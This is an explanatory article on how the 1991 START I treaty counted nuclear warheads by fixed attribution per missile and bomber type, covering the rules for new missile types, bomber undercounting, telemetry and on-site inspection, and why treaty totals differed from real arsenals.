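# How START I counted nuclear warheads, and why its totals differed from the real arsenals

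## What START I limited and what it counted as a warhead

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, committed the United States and the Soviet Union to reducing their long-range nuclear forces. George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991, after about seven years of negotiation. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads. To calculate the totals, the two governments agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and bomber, then multiplied it by the number of launchers or aircraft of that type, instead of counting individual warheads. The result could be thousands of weapons higher or lower than the real arsenal.

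The Soviet Union broke up five months after START I was signed, and its successors first had to settle which of them would be parties to the treaty. Nikolai Sokov recounts that under the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan together took the Soviet Union's place, and all but Russia committed to becoming non-nuclear states.

START I took effect on 5 December 1994. Under Article XVII, in NTI's *START I Treaty*, it entered into force on the day the parties exchanged their ratification documents, and President Clinton (1994) welcomed that exchange the same day in *Remarks at the Denuclearization Agreements Signing Ceremony in Budapest*. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*, a 2010 briefing for the US Congress, wrongly gives 4 December. The date of entry into force determined both the deadline for completing the reductions, 5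 December 2001, and the end of the treaty's fifteen-year term, 5 December 2009, when it expired. Both dates are in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)*.

### The limits

The treaty covered three kinds of delivery system. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 km, deployed in silos or on road and rail launchers. The treaty also covered submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) with a range of at least 600 km. The heavy bombers were the American B-52, B-1 and B-2 and the Soviet Tu-95 and Tu-160.

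START I did not limit shorter-range weapons. Soviet negotiators had wanted to include American aircraft based in Europe and on carriers, but the United States refused. Only a separate political declaration covered long-range nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines.

Article II set the limits below. The starting figures come from the US government's commentary on the treaty, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. An "attributed" warhead is one the treaty assigns to a missile or bomber, whatever it actually carries. Some sources use "accountable" instead.

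| Quantity | Limit after seven years | United States, September 1990 | Soviet Union, September 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles (deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers) | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Heavy ICBMs, within the 1,600 | 154 | none | 308 |
| Attributed warheads, all delivery vehicles | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Attributed warheads on ICBMs and SLBMs, within the 6,000 | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
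| Attributed warheads on mobile ICBMs, within the 4,900 | 1,100 | within the limit | within the limit |
| Attributed warheads on heavy ICBMs, within the 4,900 | 1,540 | none | 3,080 |
| Total throw-weight of ICBMs and SLBMs, metric tons | 3,600 | 2,361.3 | 6,626.3 |

Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send towards its targets: the warheads, the stage that releases them, guidance and decoys. In practice, the only "heavy ICBM" was the Soviet SS-18. The treaty attributed ten warheads to each SS-18, so 154 of them counted as 1,540 warheads. The United States had pressed for the limits on heavy and mobile missiles because it worried that the Soviet Union could use these missiles to exceed the warhead ceiling.

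The warhead limits were nested, with each smaller limit counting toward the larger one. A side that used all 4,900 attributed warheads allowed on missiles had 1,100 left for bombers. The treaty lowered the overall ceiling in three steps, to 9,150 attributed warheads after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven.

The last step amounts to a cut of 43 percent for the United States and 42 percent for the Soviet Union from September 1990 levels. US officials warned in the same commentary that no single percentage could represent the reductions accurately, citing the counting rules as one reason.

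### A warhead that is not an object

START I limited warheads less directly than senior officials claimed in the spring of 1990, as the treaty's own wording shows. The Washington Post's *START Treaty Will impose First Numerical Limits on Warheads* (1990) reported their view that direct limits on warheads, the first in any treaty, were its great improvement on earlier agreements, under which both arsenals had grown. The treaty was still an improvement on one that limited only missiles and bombers.

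Item 123 of the US State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defines a warhead as "a unit of account" for counting towards the 6,000 limit and its sublimits. US officials noted in their commentary on the definitions that the treaty never uses "warhead" for a physical object. The drafters called the object on a missile a "reentry vehicle", the part that carries a weapon down through the atmosphere, and used "ALCM" (air-launched cruise missile), "armaments" or "weapons" for bombers.

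An ICBM carrying conventional explosives would still have added its full number of warheads to the total. The American negotiators intended this, because otherwise a side could have taken missiles out of the count by declaring them non-nuclear.

The treaty counted warheads this way because, according to the Congressional Research Service, both governments wanted fewer warheads but had no way to monitor how many each missile or bomber carried. Satellites could photograph silos, missile submarines and bombers on runways, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose. The monitoring measures therefore dealt mostly with delivery systems, and the two sides verified the limits on deployed weapons indirectly, as the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) describes.

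Much of the treaty protects this kind of counting. Article IX forbade each side from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors, and from using most forms of concealment against them. Under Article XII, each side could ask the other up to seven times a year to display weapons in the open, such as all the movable heavy bombers at one air base or a sample of the mobile missile launchers. The display had to begin within twelve hours of the request.

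Article XI gave each side the right to inspect individual deployed missiles and check that each held no more reentry vehicles than its attributed number. If inspectors found two reentry vehicles on a missile with an attributed number of three, the missile passed and still counted as three.

### Where the numbers stood

The attributed numbers are in the Memorandum of Understanding, a database that forms an integral part of the treaty, rather than in the treaty's main text. Its opening section lists the number of warheads attributed to each type of missile and bomber, and the throw-weight of each missile type. The rest lists the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of each side's launchers, missiles and bombers.

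According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the parties agreed by signing to the warhead numbers attributed to existing missile types, but not to each other's inventories. Each side reported its own inventory, and the other could dispute the figures later because signing did not count as accepting them.

The first set of data described the forces as of 1 September 1990. Once the treaty was in force, the parties exchanged a full update every six months and reported most changes between updates within five days. Inspectors could make up to 15 visits a year to check the updates. The State Department published summaries of the data. One that the Acronym Institute reproduced has an easily missed note below the figures that all the data reflects "specific START counting rules".

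### The arithmetic

For each type of missile or bomber, take the number of launchers or aircraft that count under the treaty, multiply it by the number of warheads attributed to that type, and add up the results:

**attributed total = sum over all types of (N × a)**

where N is the number of launchers or bombers counted and a is the number of warheads attributed to each.

In September 1990, the United States had 50 Peacekeeper land-based missiles counted as carrying ten warheads each, 500 Minuteman IIIs at three and 450 Minuteman IIs at one, which gives 500 + 1,500 + 450 = 2,450 warheads. By the Arms Control Association's breakdown, submarine missiles added 5,760 and bombers 2,353, for the total of 10,563 in the table.

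The actual total has the same form, with the real quantities in place of both factors: n, the launchers that hold a missile and the bombers in service, and w, the weapons each really carries or has assigned to it. For any one type the gap between the treaty's figure and the real one splits into two parts:

**(N × a) − (n × w) = (N − n) × a + n × (a − w)**

The term (N − n) × a comes from launchers that counted even though they held no missile. Article III treated every deployed launcher as containing one missile, even after the missile was removed. Neither side could lower its total by removing missiles from their silos, and a removed missile that stayed at its base was not counted a second time. The rule also applied before any missile arrived. A new silo counted once its concrete had been poured or twelve months after digging began, whichever came earlier. A submarine's tubes counted once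 the submarine first entered the water.

The term n × (a − w) is the part of the difference that comes from how many warheads each missile carries. For example, an invented missile type might have 100 silos and ten attributed warheads per missile, with missiles in only 90 of the silos and eight warheads on each. The treaty total would be 1,000 and the actual total 720. The ten empty silos account for 100 of the 280-warhead difference, and the lighter loads account for 180.

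For missiles, both terms either raise the treaty's figure or leave it unchanged, because Article V forbade either side to deploy a missile with more reentry vehicles than its attributed number. The old Soviet SS-11 was an exception. Some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles that could not be aimed at separate targets, and the missile counted as one warhead. For bombers, the load term usually lowers the figure, because the negotiators deliberately undercounted bomber weapons. The 95 American B-1s counted as 95 warheads, but Mehuron's 1992 magazine chart, *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal*, listed 1,520 weapons for the same aircraft, or 16 each.

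An overcount on missiles can therefore offset an undercount on bombers. Even if the treaty total matched the actual one, the count for any particular type could still be wrong.

### Four quantities under one name

Writers on START I use "warheads" to mean at least four different things. One is attributed warheads, the treaty's figure, calculated by the multiplication above. Another is the physical warheads loaded on missiles, which inspectors could check one missile at a time.

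Weapons assigned to bombers are typically in storage rather than on the aircraft, as the analyst Tom Collina explained in a comment that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted during the debate over New START, the 2010 successor treaty. Counting the weapons on the bombers on an ordinary day would give a number near zero, while counting what the bombers could carry would give thousands. Comparisons with the treaty's figure normally take a middle course, adding the weapons assigned to bombers to the warheads loaded on missiles to get the actual total. That total is less certain than it looks, because the bomber portion depends on which weapons an analyst considers assigned.

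The whole stockpile is larger still because it also includes spares, warheads removed from missiles and stored, and all the shorter-range weapons that the negotiators left out.

START I set no limit on stored warheads and did not require either side to destroy any. The ceilings in Article II applied to warheads attributed to deployed missiles and bombers. The elimination rules in Article VII covered missiles, launchers, bombers and support equipment, but not warheads. The closest the treaty came to regulating stored weapons was in Article IV, which required storage areas for bomber weapons to be at least 100 km from any base for non-nuclear heavy bombers, so that those aircraft could not quickly be loaded with nuclear weapons. The article did not limit how many weapons a storage area could hold.

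Public statements tended to blur this distinction. Clinton said in Budapest that the treaty would "eliminate over 9,000 warheads from our arsenals". The two sides' attributed totals for September 1990 add up to 20,834, which is 8,834 more than the combined limit of 12,000. That difference is close enough to Clinton's figure to suggest that he was describing a fall in the treaty's count. The US *Senate Executive Report 104-10*, on the follow-on treaty START II, more carefully states that START "theoretically limits" each side to 6,000 warheads. A country could meet that limit by scrapping launchers and bombers and storing every warhead they had carried.

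## How each missile type was given a fixed number of warheads

START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, a method known as type attribution. Article III, paragraph 4, set out how that number was determined. The two governments listed in the Memorandum of Understanding the numbers for missiles already in service in 1991, and they agreed on a formula for missiles that either side might build later.

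### Missiles already in service

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev settled most of the numbers before the treaty, at their Washington summit in December 1987, and the joint statement from that meeting lists them. The US government's commentary on the treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists, records one later change, which cut the count for the SS-N-18, a Soviet submarine missile, from seven warheads to three. In March 1990, more than a year before the signing, the negotiators confirmed that neither side would test or deploy a missile with more reentry vehicles than the 1987 statement listed for it.

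Paragraph 4(a) of the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* therefore only needs to refer to the Memorandum. The table below gives the warhead numbers for the main missile types. The two sides used different names for Soviet missiles, so the treaty lists both.

| Missile | Soviet name | Launched from | Attributed warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Minuteman II | | silos | 1 |
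| Minuteman III | | silos | 3 |
| Peacekeeper (MX) | | silos | 10 |
| Trident I | | submarines | 8 |
| Trident II | | submarines | 8 |
| **Soviet Union** | | | |
| SS-11 | RS-10 | silos | 1 |
| SS-18 | RS-20 | silos | 10 |
| SS-19 | RS-18 | silos | 6 |
| SS-24 | RS-22 | silos and trains | 10 |
| SS-25 | RS-12M | road vehicles | 1 |
| SS-N-18 | RSM-50 | submarines | 3 |
| SS-N-20 | RSM-52 | submarines | 10 |
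| SS-N-23 | RSM-54 | submarines | 4 |

The number of warheads attributed to each missile of a given type stayed the same as the size of the force changed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* compares the Memorandum data for September 1990 and July 2001. The count of Minuteman IIIs rose from 500 to 526 and their attributed warheads from 1,500 to 1,578, or three per missile at both dates.

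A side could lower some of these numbers, within limits, but Article V prohibited raising any of them. The SS-18's count had to stay at ten. According to the official commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, the opening section of the Memorandum leaves space for changed values for the other missiles but not for the SS-18.

Paragraph 4(d) counts each reentry vehicle as one warhead, but a separate agreed statement made an exception for the SS-11. A hundred SS-11s with three reentry vehicles each would have carried 300 warheads but counted as 100. The negotiators did not extend this exception to future missiles, so the ordinary rules for new types would have applied to any new missile whose reentry vehicles could not be aimed separately.

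### The formula for new missiles

For a missile type that did not exist in 1991, the warhead count started from the highest number of reentry vehicles with which it had been flight-tested. This rule left open what counted as testing a missile with, for example, ten reentry vehicles.

Most missiles with several warheads carry them on a small manoeuvring stage. After the main engines burn out, this stage points itself towards one target, releases a reentry vehicle, turns towards the next target and does the same again. Engineers could rehearse that sequence ten times in one flight and release only four reentry vehicles, and they would still learn a good deal about how a ten-warhead missile would perform. Paragraph 4(c) dealt with this by counting the manoeuvre itself:

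**tested number = reentry vehicles released + release manoeuvres in which nothing was released**

The flight in this example counts as a test with 4 + 6 = 10 reentry vehicles. The U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* describes the manoeuvre as one connected with aiming at a point and releasing reentry vehicles there, whether or not any were released. Manoeuvres for releasing decoys did not count, as long as they differed from those for releasing reentry vehicles.

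A side could also have built a missile with room for ten warheads, tested it with two and declared it a two-warhead missile. The treaty's answer was a minimum, which negotiators called the 40 percent rule. It assumes that reentry vehicles take up at least 40 percent of a missile's throw-weight, and works out how many of the lightest ones would fit:

**a = the larger of t and (0.4 × T ÷ m, rounded down)**

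Here a is the attributed number, t the highest number tested, T the missile's accountable throw-weight and m the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type.

The official commentary gives an example. A new missile has a throw-weight of 1,100 kg, and its lightest reentry vehicle weighs 100 kg. Forty percent of 1,100 is 440, and 440 divided by 100 is 4.4, which rounds down to 4. If its owner had tested this missile with two reentry vehicles, it would still count as four. If the owner had tested it with six, it would count as six, because the rule sets only a minimum. (The treaty's wording is slightly odd here. It asks for the nearest integer "smaller than the result", so on a literal reading a result of exactly 4 would give 3.)

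The 40 percent figure was a concession to the Soviet side. On modern missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, reentry vehicles take up about half the throw-weight, and the rest goes on fuel, the releasing stage, guidance and other items. Some Soviet designs were less efficient, so a rule based on half might have attributed more warheads to them than they could carry. The Soviet negotiators insisted on 40 percent to prevent this. In the official example, half would have given 5.5, and so a minimum of five warheads instead of four. As a result of the concession, an efficient missile could have room for about one warhead more than the minimum.

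The weight of the reentry vehicle matters as much as the throw-weight. With a 200 kg reentry vehicle, the same missile has a minimum of two warheads, since 440 ÷ 200 = 2.2. A government might therefore have tested only heavy reentry vehicles to get a low number, then switched to lighter ones later. Article V prevented this by barring both sides from testing a new type, once it had its number, with lighter reentry vehicles or a larger throw-weight if that would have raised the number.

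A government also could not keep the throw-weight figure down by testing the missile with a light payload. Under the U.S. State Department's *Throw-weight Protocol*, the greatest throw-weight that a new type demonstrated in testing had to at least equal the calculated maximum it could deliver over 11,000 km for a land-based missile, or 9,500 km for a submarine missile.

The 40 percent rule also covered new missiles with a single warhead. Such a missile counted as one warhead only if 0.4 × T ÷ m was less than two, which means its reentry vehicle had to weigh more than a fifth of the throw-weight. For the 1,100 kg missile, the threshold is 220 kg. A missile of that size with one 100 kg reentry vehicle would have counted as four warheads, because it had room for more than one.

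Two gaps remained. The first concerned the front section, the part of the missile that holds the reentry vehicles. The 40 percent rule was meant for new multiple-warhead missiles with a front section of a familiar design. If the design was fundamentally new, the parties had to agree whether the rule applied, through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where they settled questions about the treaty. Until they agreed, the missile was counted at the highest number of reentry vehicles it had been tested with, with no minimum. Each side could have at most two new types of this kind while the treaty lasted.

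There was also a gap when a silo or submarine came under the limits before its intended missile had been flight-tested, because an untested missile had no warhead number. US officials believed that, unless the parties agreed otherwise, the owner could comply only by declaring that the launcher held an existing type of missile and counting it at that type's number. The owner would then notify the other side of a conversion once the new missile was ready.

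### Where the agreed number was below capacity

The Congressional Research Service notes that the numbers for existing types mostly matched the highest number of warheads that each missile had carried in tests and could be equipped to carry. Important exceptions included the Trident II, which could carry 12 warheads but counted as eight, and the SS-18, which the Soviet Union had tested with 12 or 14 but which counted as ten. The SS-18 would have counted as at least 12 under the rule for new types, but its number came from the agreement of December 1987.

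The room left over on a type is the number of missiles multiplied by the difference between capacity and attributed number. The United States came to have 336 launch tubes for Trident II, 24 on each of 14 submarines, and the treaty allowed the Soviet Union 154 SS-18s:

- Trident II: 336 × (12 − 8) = 1,344
- SS-18: 154 × (14 − 10) = 616, or 308 if the true maximum was 12

For Trident II alone, that equals 27 percent of the 4,900 attributed warheads that each side could have on missiles.

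The missiles had room for these warheads, but no one had deployed them. Article V prohibited loading any missile with more warheads than its attributed number or with more than ten reentry vehicles, so a Trident II with 12 or an SS-18 with 14 would have broken both rules. In November 2005 the United States reaffirmed that its Trident IIs carried no more than eight warheads each and would not carry more during the treaty's term. To use the extra room, either government would have needed enough spare warheads and would have had to violate or leave the treaty.

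The spare room is therefore different from the gap between treaty totals and real arsenals. A missile could carry fewer warheads than its attributed number and still have room for more than that number. A Trident II carrying six warheads would have been counted as having eight, an overcount of two, and would also have had uncounted room for four beyond those eight.

### When a missile became a new type

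Since the number of an existing type could not go up, a government that wanted more warheads on a missile had one legal route, which was to build a missile that counted as a new type. The definition of a new type therefore mattered a great deal. The U.S. State Department text lists six differences, and a missile had to differ from every type already declared in at least one of them:

- the number of stages;
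- the type of propellant in any stage;
- launch weight, by 10 percent or more;
- the length of the missile without its front section, or of the first stage, by 10 percent or more;
- the diameter of the first stage, by 5 percent or more;
- throw-weight, by an increase of 21 percent or more, together with a change of 5 percent or more in the length of the first stage.

Changing the diameter of a two-metre-wide first stage by ten centimetres was enough to make a missile count as a new type. A large gain in throw-weight was not enough by itself. If engineers improved a missile without changing its dimensions, weight, stages or propellants, it kept its old warhead number, even though it might now be able to carry more.

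The negotiators quickly agreed on what to measure, but not on how much a missile had to differ from existing ones to count as new. The United States wanted high thresholds. According to the Congressional Research Service, it feared that low thresholds would let the Soviet Union take a missile almost identical to an existing one, declare it new and give it more warheads. The Soviet Union might then secretly fit the older missiles with the same front end, and the two would have been hard to tell apart from the outside. This was one of the last issues the negotiators resolved.

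A similar case arose near the end of the treaty's life. In 2007 Russia began testing the RS-24, a missile with several warheads that looked much like the single-warhead Topol-M. Observers disagreed about whether it was a new missile or an altered Topol-M, and the legality of the tests depended on the answer. If it was a Topol-M, its attributed number was one, and testing it with more warheads violated Article V. If it met any one of the six criteria for a new type, Russia could test it with several reentry vehicles but would have had to accept whatever attributed number the formula produced. The extra warheads alone did not make it a new type, because the number of warheads is not among the six criteria. Russia had not deployed the RS-24 when START I expired in December 2009, so the missile never entered the treaty's totals.

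The RS-24 also shows a weakness in fixing warhead numbers by type. A small difference in length or diameter can decide whether a missile counts as one warhead or several. The classification would have mattered much less if the treaty had counted the warheads each missile actually carried.

### Checking flight tests

Both the formula for new types and the ban on testing above the attributed number depended on knowing what happened during a test. Before START I, each side had listened to the other's telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits by radio during a test. Either side could keep the other from getting this data by encrypting the signals, jamming the receivers, or recording the data on board and recovering it afterwards.

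Article X banned these practices, with limited exceptions, and required each side to hand over tapes of the data. Each side also had to supply the information needed to interpret the tapes, including which channels carried data on the missile's acceleration and the commands that separated its stages and reentry vehicles. Analysts could then count the releases in a test and look for manoeuvres in which the missile released nothing. The United States had insisted on a nearly complete ban because it considered the data critical to checking throw-weight and warhead numbers.

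The main exception let each side withhold some measurements from the front section in up to eleven tests a year. This could have become a loophole, because each side could encrypt transmissions from the reentry vehicles within limits. The treaty therefore forbade sending data about the booster or the releasing stage through a reentry vehicle's transmitter.

### Opening the missiles

Tests showed what a missile could do, but not what a particular missile in a silo was carrying. To check this, each side could conduct up to ten reentry-vehicle inspections a year, starting 165 days after the treaty took effect. The inspectors chose a missile at short notice, and the host had to open it.

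The procedure had to satisfy two demands. The inspectors needed to be sure that nobody had removed a reentry vehicle before they looked, and the host wanted to keep the design of its weapons secret. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* sets out the steps for a missile in a silo:

1. The inspectors confirm that the silo is the one they chose. The host may not take any reentry vehicles off the missile from the moment of their choice until the viewing is over.
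2. They watch the top of the silo from no more than 50 metres away while the host opens it. Escorts must show that any vehicle or container entering or leaving the area holds no reentry vehicles.
3. The host prepares the front section for viewing, either in the silo or somewhere else. It may do this out of the inspectors' sight, but they can search the vehicles and rooms involved and watch the exits or seal them.
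4. The host may put covers over the reentry vehicles, as long as the inspectors can still tell that there are no more than the attributed number. They may measure hard covers beforehand.
5. The inspectors look at the front section for up to 15 minutes, from a place no more than five metres away. If an escort claims that some object is not a reentry vehicle, the host has to demonstrate this to their satisfaction.

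The rules for submarines were similar. A submarine could travel to a special site for the viewing, but it had to stay on the surface and in the inspectors' sight. The treaty exempted submarines in dry dock, but allowed no more than two in dry dock within five kilometres of each base so that neither side could use the exemption to avoid inspection. It also banned underground shelters that missile submarines could enter. The Soviet Union had once been building three such shelters.

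Ten inspections a year could cover only a small part of either force. At that rate, looking once at each of the 308 SS-18s deployed in 1990 would have taken 31 years. The value of the inspections came from the host's not knowing which missile the inspectors would choose. If a share p of the missiles carried too many reentry vehicles, and the inspectors chose k missiles at random, then:

**chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

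If a government had overloaded 100 missiles in a force of 500, and all ten inspections in a year went to that force, the chance of discovery would have been about 89 percent. With ten overloaded missiles, it would have been about 18 percent in one year and 64 percent over five. These probabilities assume that inspectors would recognise any overloaded missile they saw. Inspections on this scale deterred large-scale cheating well but did little to deter overloading a handful of missiles, which would have made little difference to the balance between two arsenals of thousands of warheads.

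That assumption came into question with Trident II. The United States placed a hard cover over the missile's front section before inspectors viewed it, which raised concerns about whether they could confirm that it hid no more than eight reentry vehicles. Scoop's *JCIC-XXVII* (2005), a US diplomatic cable, contains the American statement on how to resolve these concerns. In February 2005 the United States held a demonstration at its submarine base in Kings Bay, Georgia, and then added a measurement to the normal procedure.

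After the 15 minutes of viewing, two pairs of inspectors each watched base staff measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. The expected distance was 23 or 24 centimetres, depending on the missile's configuration. If both measurements were within three centimetres of that figure, the inspectors accepted that the cover was sitting on the missile as it had at Kings Bay. In their report they entered an asterisk instead of a number, with a note that the measurement had "indirectly confirmed" the limit of eight.

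The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that START I required inspectors to verify only the maximum number of reentry vehicles on a missile, so they left without an exact count. If the maximum was eight, a measurement that ruled out a ninth was enough, even if it could not distinguish eight from five.

### Counting by type or by real load

The main argument for type attribution is that it is easy to verify. Each side could count the other's launchers using satellites and exchanged data, and inspectors had to check only that no missile carried more warheads than its attributed number. If a missile carried fewer, the other side's security was not harmed. Counting actual warheads requires each government to declare how many its missiles carry and to let inspectors check those declarations. New START, which the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*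 describes as counting the actual warheads on deployed missiles, adopted this method in 2010, after the two countries had spent fifteen years inspecting each other's missiles.

Type attribution also partly accounts for warheads that a country could add later. If the United States had 500 Minuteman IIIs, half with three warheads and half with one, the real total would be 250 × 3 + 250 × 1 = 1,000, but the treaty total would be 500 × 3 = 1,500. Moving 500 warheads from storage onto the single-warhead missiles would raise the real total by half but leave the treaty total unchanged, because every missile already counted as three warheads. Under a count of real loads, the same change could take a country from well inside its limit to well outside it in the time needed to load the missiles.

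That protection covered only the attributed number of warheads, not the four more that each Trident II could have carried. The treaty's figure was therefore an agreed capacity, lower than the missile's physical capacity.

In the same example, a force of 1,000 warheads has a treaty total of 1,500, and the total would be the same if the force had 500 warheads or 1,500. The error is small when most missiles carry full loads, as they did when the two sides agreed on the numbers. It grows as governments remove warheads from missiles but keep the launchers, and by 2009 it had made the treaty totals far too high. Under START I, a government could not lower its total just by carrying fewer warheads. It had to eliminate launchers or use the treaty's formal procedure for lowering the number assigned to a missile, so that the other side could check the reduction.

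## How bomber weapons were undercounted

START I usually counted fewer warheads for a bomber than the weapons assigned to it. An American bomber with twenty cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and a bomber full of nuclear bombs counted as one.

### The rule

The number of warheads START I counted for a bomber depended on whether it was equipped for nuclear air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) with a range above 600 km. A bomber equipped for these missiles, called an "ALCM bomber" here, can release them from far outside the enemy's air defences. Other bombers, which analysts call penetrating bombers, have to fly through the defences and attack with short-range missiles or gravity bombs, which simply fall on the target.

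Article III of the treaty, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, set the attributed numbers, and Article V capped the number of ALCMs:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Each ALCM bomber, up to the threshold | 10 warheads | 8 warheads |
| Threshold | 150 bombers | 180 bombers |
| Each ALCM bomber beyond the threshold | the highest ALCM load of its type and variant | the highest ALCM load of its type and variant |
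| Most long-range nuclear ALCMs allowed on one bomber | 20 | 16 |
| Every other nuclear-armed bomber | 1 warhead | 1 warhead |

The Soviet number was lower because Soviet bombers were equipped for fewer ALCMs. As a formula, the American total was:

**bomber warheads = 10 × (ALCM bombers, up to 150) + (highest loads of any ALCM bombers beyond 150) + (other nuclear bombers)**

The official commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists uses the B-52 to illustrate how bombers above the threshold would be counted. A B-52G would count as 12 warheads. Some B-52Hs were equipped for 12 ALCMs and others for 20, so any B-52H above the threshold would count as 20 unless the United States declared the two groups separate variants.

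The owner chose which of its bombers to declare as surplus. If the United States had kept 150 B-52Hs and ten B-52Gs, it could have declared the ten B-52Gs, for a total of 1,500 + 120 = 1,620 warheads. Declaring ten B-52Hs instead would have given 1,500 + 200 = 1,700.

Once the final limits applied, a country that used its full missile allowance could not have reached the threshold. It would have had 1,100 attributed warheads left for bombers, enough for 110 American or 137 Soviet ALCM bombers if it had no penetrating bombers.

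### How much could go uncounted

The official commentary works out the largest number of ALCMs that the rule could leave out below the thresholds:

- United States: 150 × (20 − 10) = 1,500
- Soviet Union: 180 × (16 − 8) = 1,440

US officials called these amounts "roughly comparable", so the two sides' different thresholds and attributed numbers gave them about the same discount, at least on paper.

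These figures leave out bombs and short-range missiles, which START I undercounted much more. Each of the 95 B-1s counted as one warhead. If each carried 16 weapons, 95 × 15 = 1,425 weapons went uncounted, nearly as many as the official maximum for all American ALCMs. The B-2 stealth bomber also counted as one and could carry 16. *Making A Virtue of Necessity* (Norris and Cochran 1990) gives a more extreme case, in which a bomber with 24 bombs and short-range missiles counted as one.

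The treaty set no limit like the 20-ALCM cap on how many of these weapons a bomber could carry. It limited the number of penetrating bombers only through the overall ceilings on delivery vehicles and attributed warheads.

### How a bomber got its category

The same airframe could count as one warhead or ten, so the treaty needed a rule for which number applied. The U.S. State Department's *Definitions Annex* divides heavy bombers into five categories: bombers equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, bombers equipped for other nuclear weapons, bombers with only non-nuclear weapons, test aircraft and training aircraft. Only the two nuclear categories counted towards the 6,000-warhead limit.

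If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, every bomber of that type counted as an ALCM bomber by default. The owner could exempt some of them only if they were not equipped for these missiles and the other side could tell them apart from those that were. Some B-52s could therefore count as ten warheads and others as one.

The difference had to be functional, meaning it affected what the aircraft could do. If the functional difference was hidden inside the aircraft, the owner also had to add a visible one outside, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*. The owner chose the distinguishing features, which did not have to be visible to satellites. Inspectors had the right to check them on the ground, as set out in the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Inspections of Heavy Bombers,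 Former Heavy Bombers, Long-Range ALCMs*. If the other side found the features unconvincing, it could take the matter to the treaty's joint commission.

START I also exempted a whole type of bomber from being counted as ALCM bombers if the country had never flight-tested a long-range nuclear ALCM from any bomber of that type. The B-2 qualified, so each one counted as one warhead as long as the United States did not test such a missile from a B-2. The US Senate report on START II notes that START I gave inspectors no right to look into the B-2's weapons bays, so the other side had to rely on the absence of tests.

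Other rules made it harder to move ALCMs onto bombers that counted as one warhead each. Bombers from different categories could not share a home base. Neither side could keep long-range nuclear ALCMs at a base for penetrating bombers, or store them within 100 km of such a base.

When a country equipped a penetrating bomber for ALCMs, the higher warhead count applied as soon as the aircraft left the workshop. If a conversion lowered the count, the new count applied only after the other side had inspected the aircraft or a 20-day inspection period had passed.

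#### Which cruise missiles mattered

The categories also depended on what counted as a long-range nuclear ALCM. *U.S. Strategic Forces Under the Prospective START Treaty* (Scouras, 1991), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, reports that in January 1990 the United States wanted to count only nuclear ALCMs with a range above 1,500 km. The Soviet Union wanted to count all ALCMs with a range above 600 km, including conventional ones. The treaty adopted the Soviet range but allowed future conventional missiles to be exempted.

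Any long-range ALCM of a type first tested from a heavy bomber by 31 December 1988 counted as nuclear, even if it carried conventional explosives. A conventional type tested later was exempt if the other side could distinguish it from nuclear ones. The United States proposed the date, and according to the Federation of American Scientists commentary on the related statements, its Tacit Rainbow missile had not flown from a heavy bomber by then. The treaty also banned long-range ALCMs with more than one nuclear weapon, so a country could not add uncounted warheads by putting several on each missile.

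#### The B-1

The B-1 was hard to classify under these rules. It was designed to launch ALCMs as well as drop bombs, and two test aircraft had flown with long-range nuclear ALCMs, so the exemption for untested types did not apply. But the Air Force had deployed the B-1 only as a penetrating bomber. If the 95 aircraft had been classed as ALCM carriers, at ten or more warheads each, they would have counted as at least 950 warheads instead of 95.

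The two governments settled the question in letters signed on the same day as the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991), a movable wall in the B-1's bomb bay would stay where it left too little room for an ALCM. The United States would also permanently cover the points where pylons for external ALCMs attached to the aircraft, using a process equivalent to welding. Two points stayed open because mechanics needed them to jack up the aircraft.

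The United States could not keep the pylons, the ALCM launchers or the special equipment for fitting them at B-1 bases. Soviet inspectors could examine every deployed B-1 during the first round of inspections.

The letters also addressed the B-1, which had room for 22 ALCMs, 14 outside and eight inside, two more than the treaty allowed. The United States had no pylons for two of the sets of attachment points, and it promised to keep those sets covered even if it later converted the aircraft to carry ALCMs. The parties agreed not to count those sets toward the B-1's maximum load.

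Conversion was still possible. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation*, an American official told the Soviet negotiators that converting one B-1 would take about 11.5 to 13.5 days. At least part of the work would have required a major repair depot, and the United States expected the Soviet Union to notice a large programme easily. These assurances gave the Soviet Union warning time, and in return it accepted a count of one warhead per bomber.

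### Reasons for the discount

The strategic case was that bombers posed less danger of a surprise attack than ballistic missiles. A missile can reach another continent in about half an hour and cannot be recalled. A bomber takes hours, so the other side has time to respond and the attacker has time to call it back. Pifer (2010), in *New START*, adds that bombers had to face air defences, which the treaty did not limit. For these reasons American negotiators regarded bombers as the least destabilising strategic weapons and wanted rules that favoured them over missiles.

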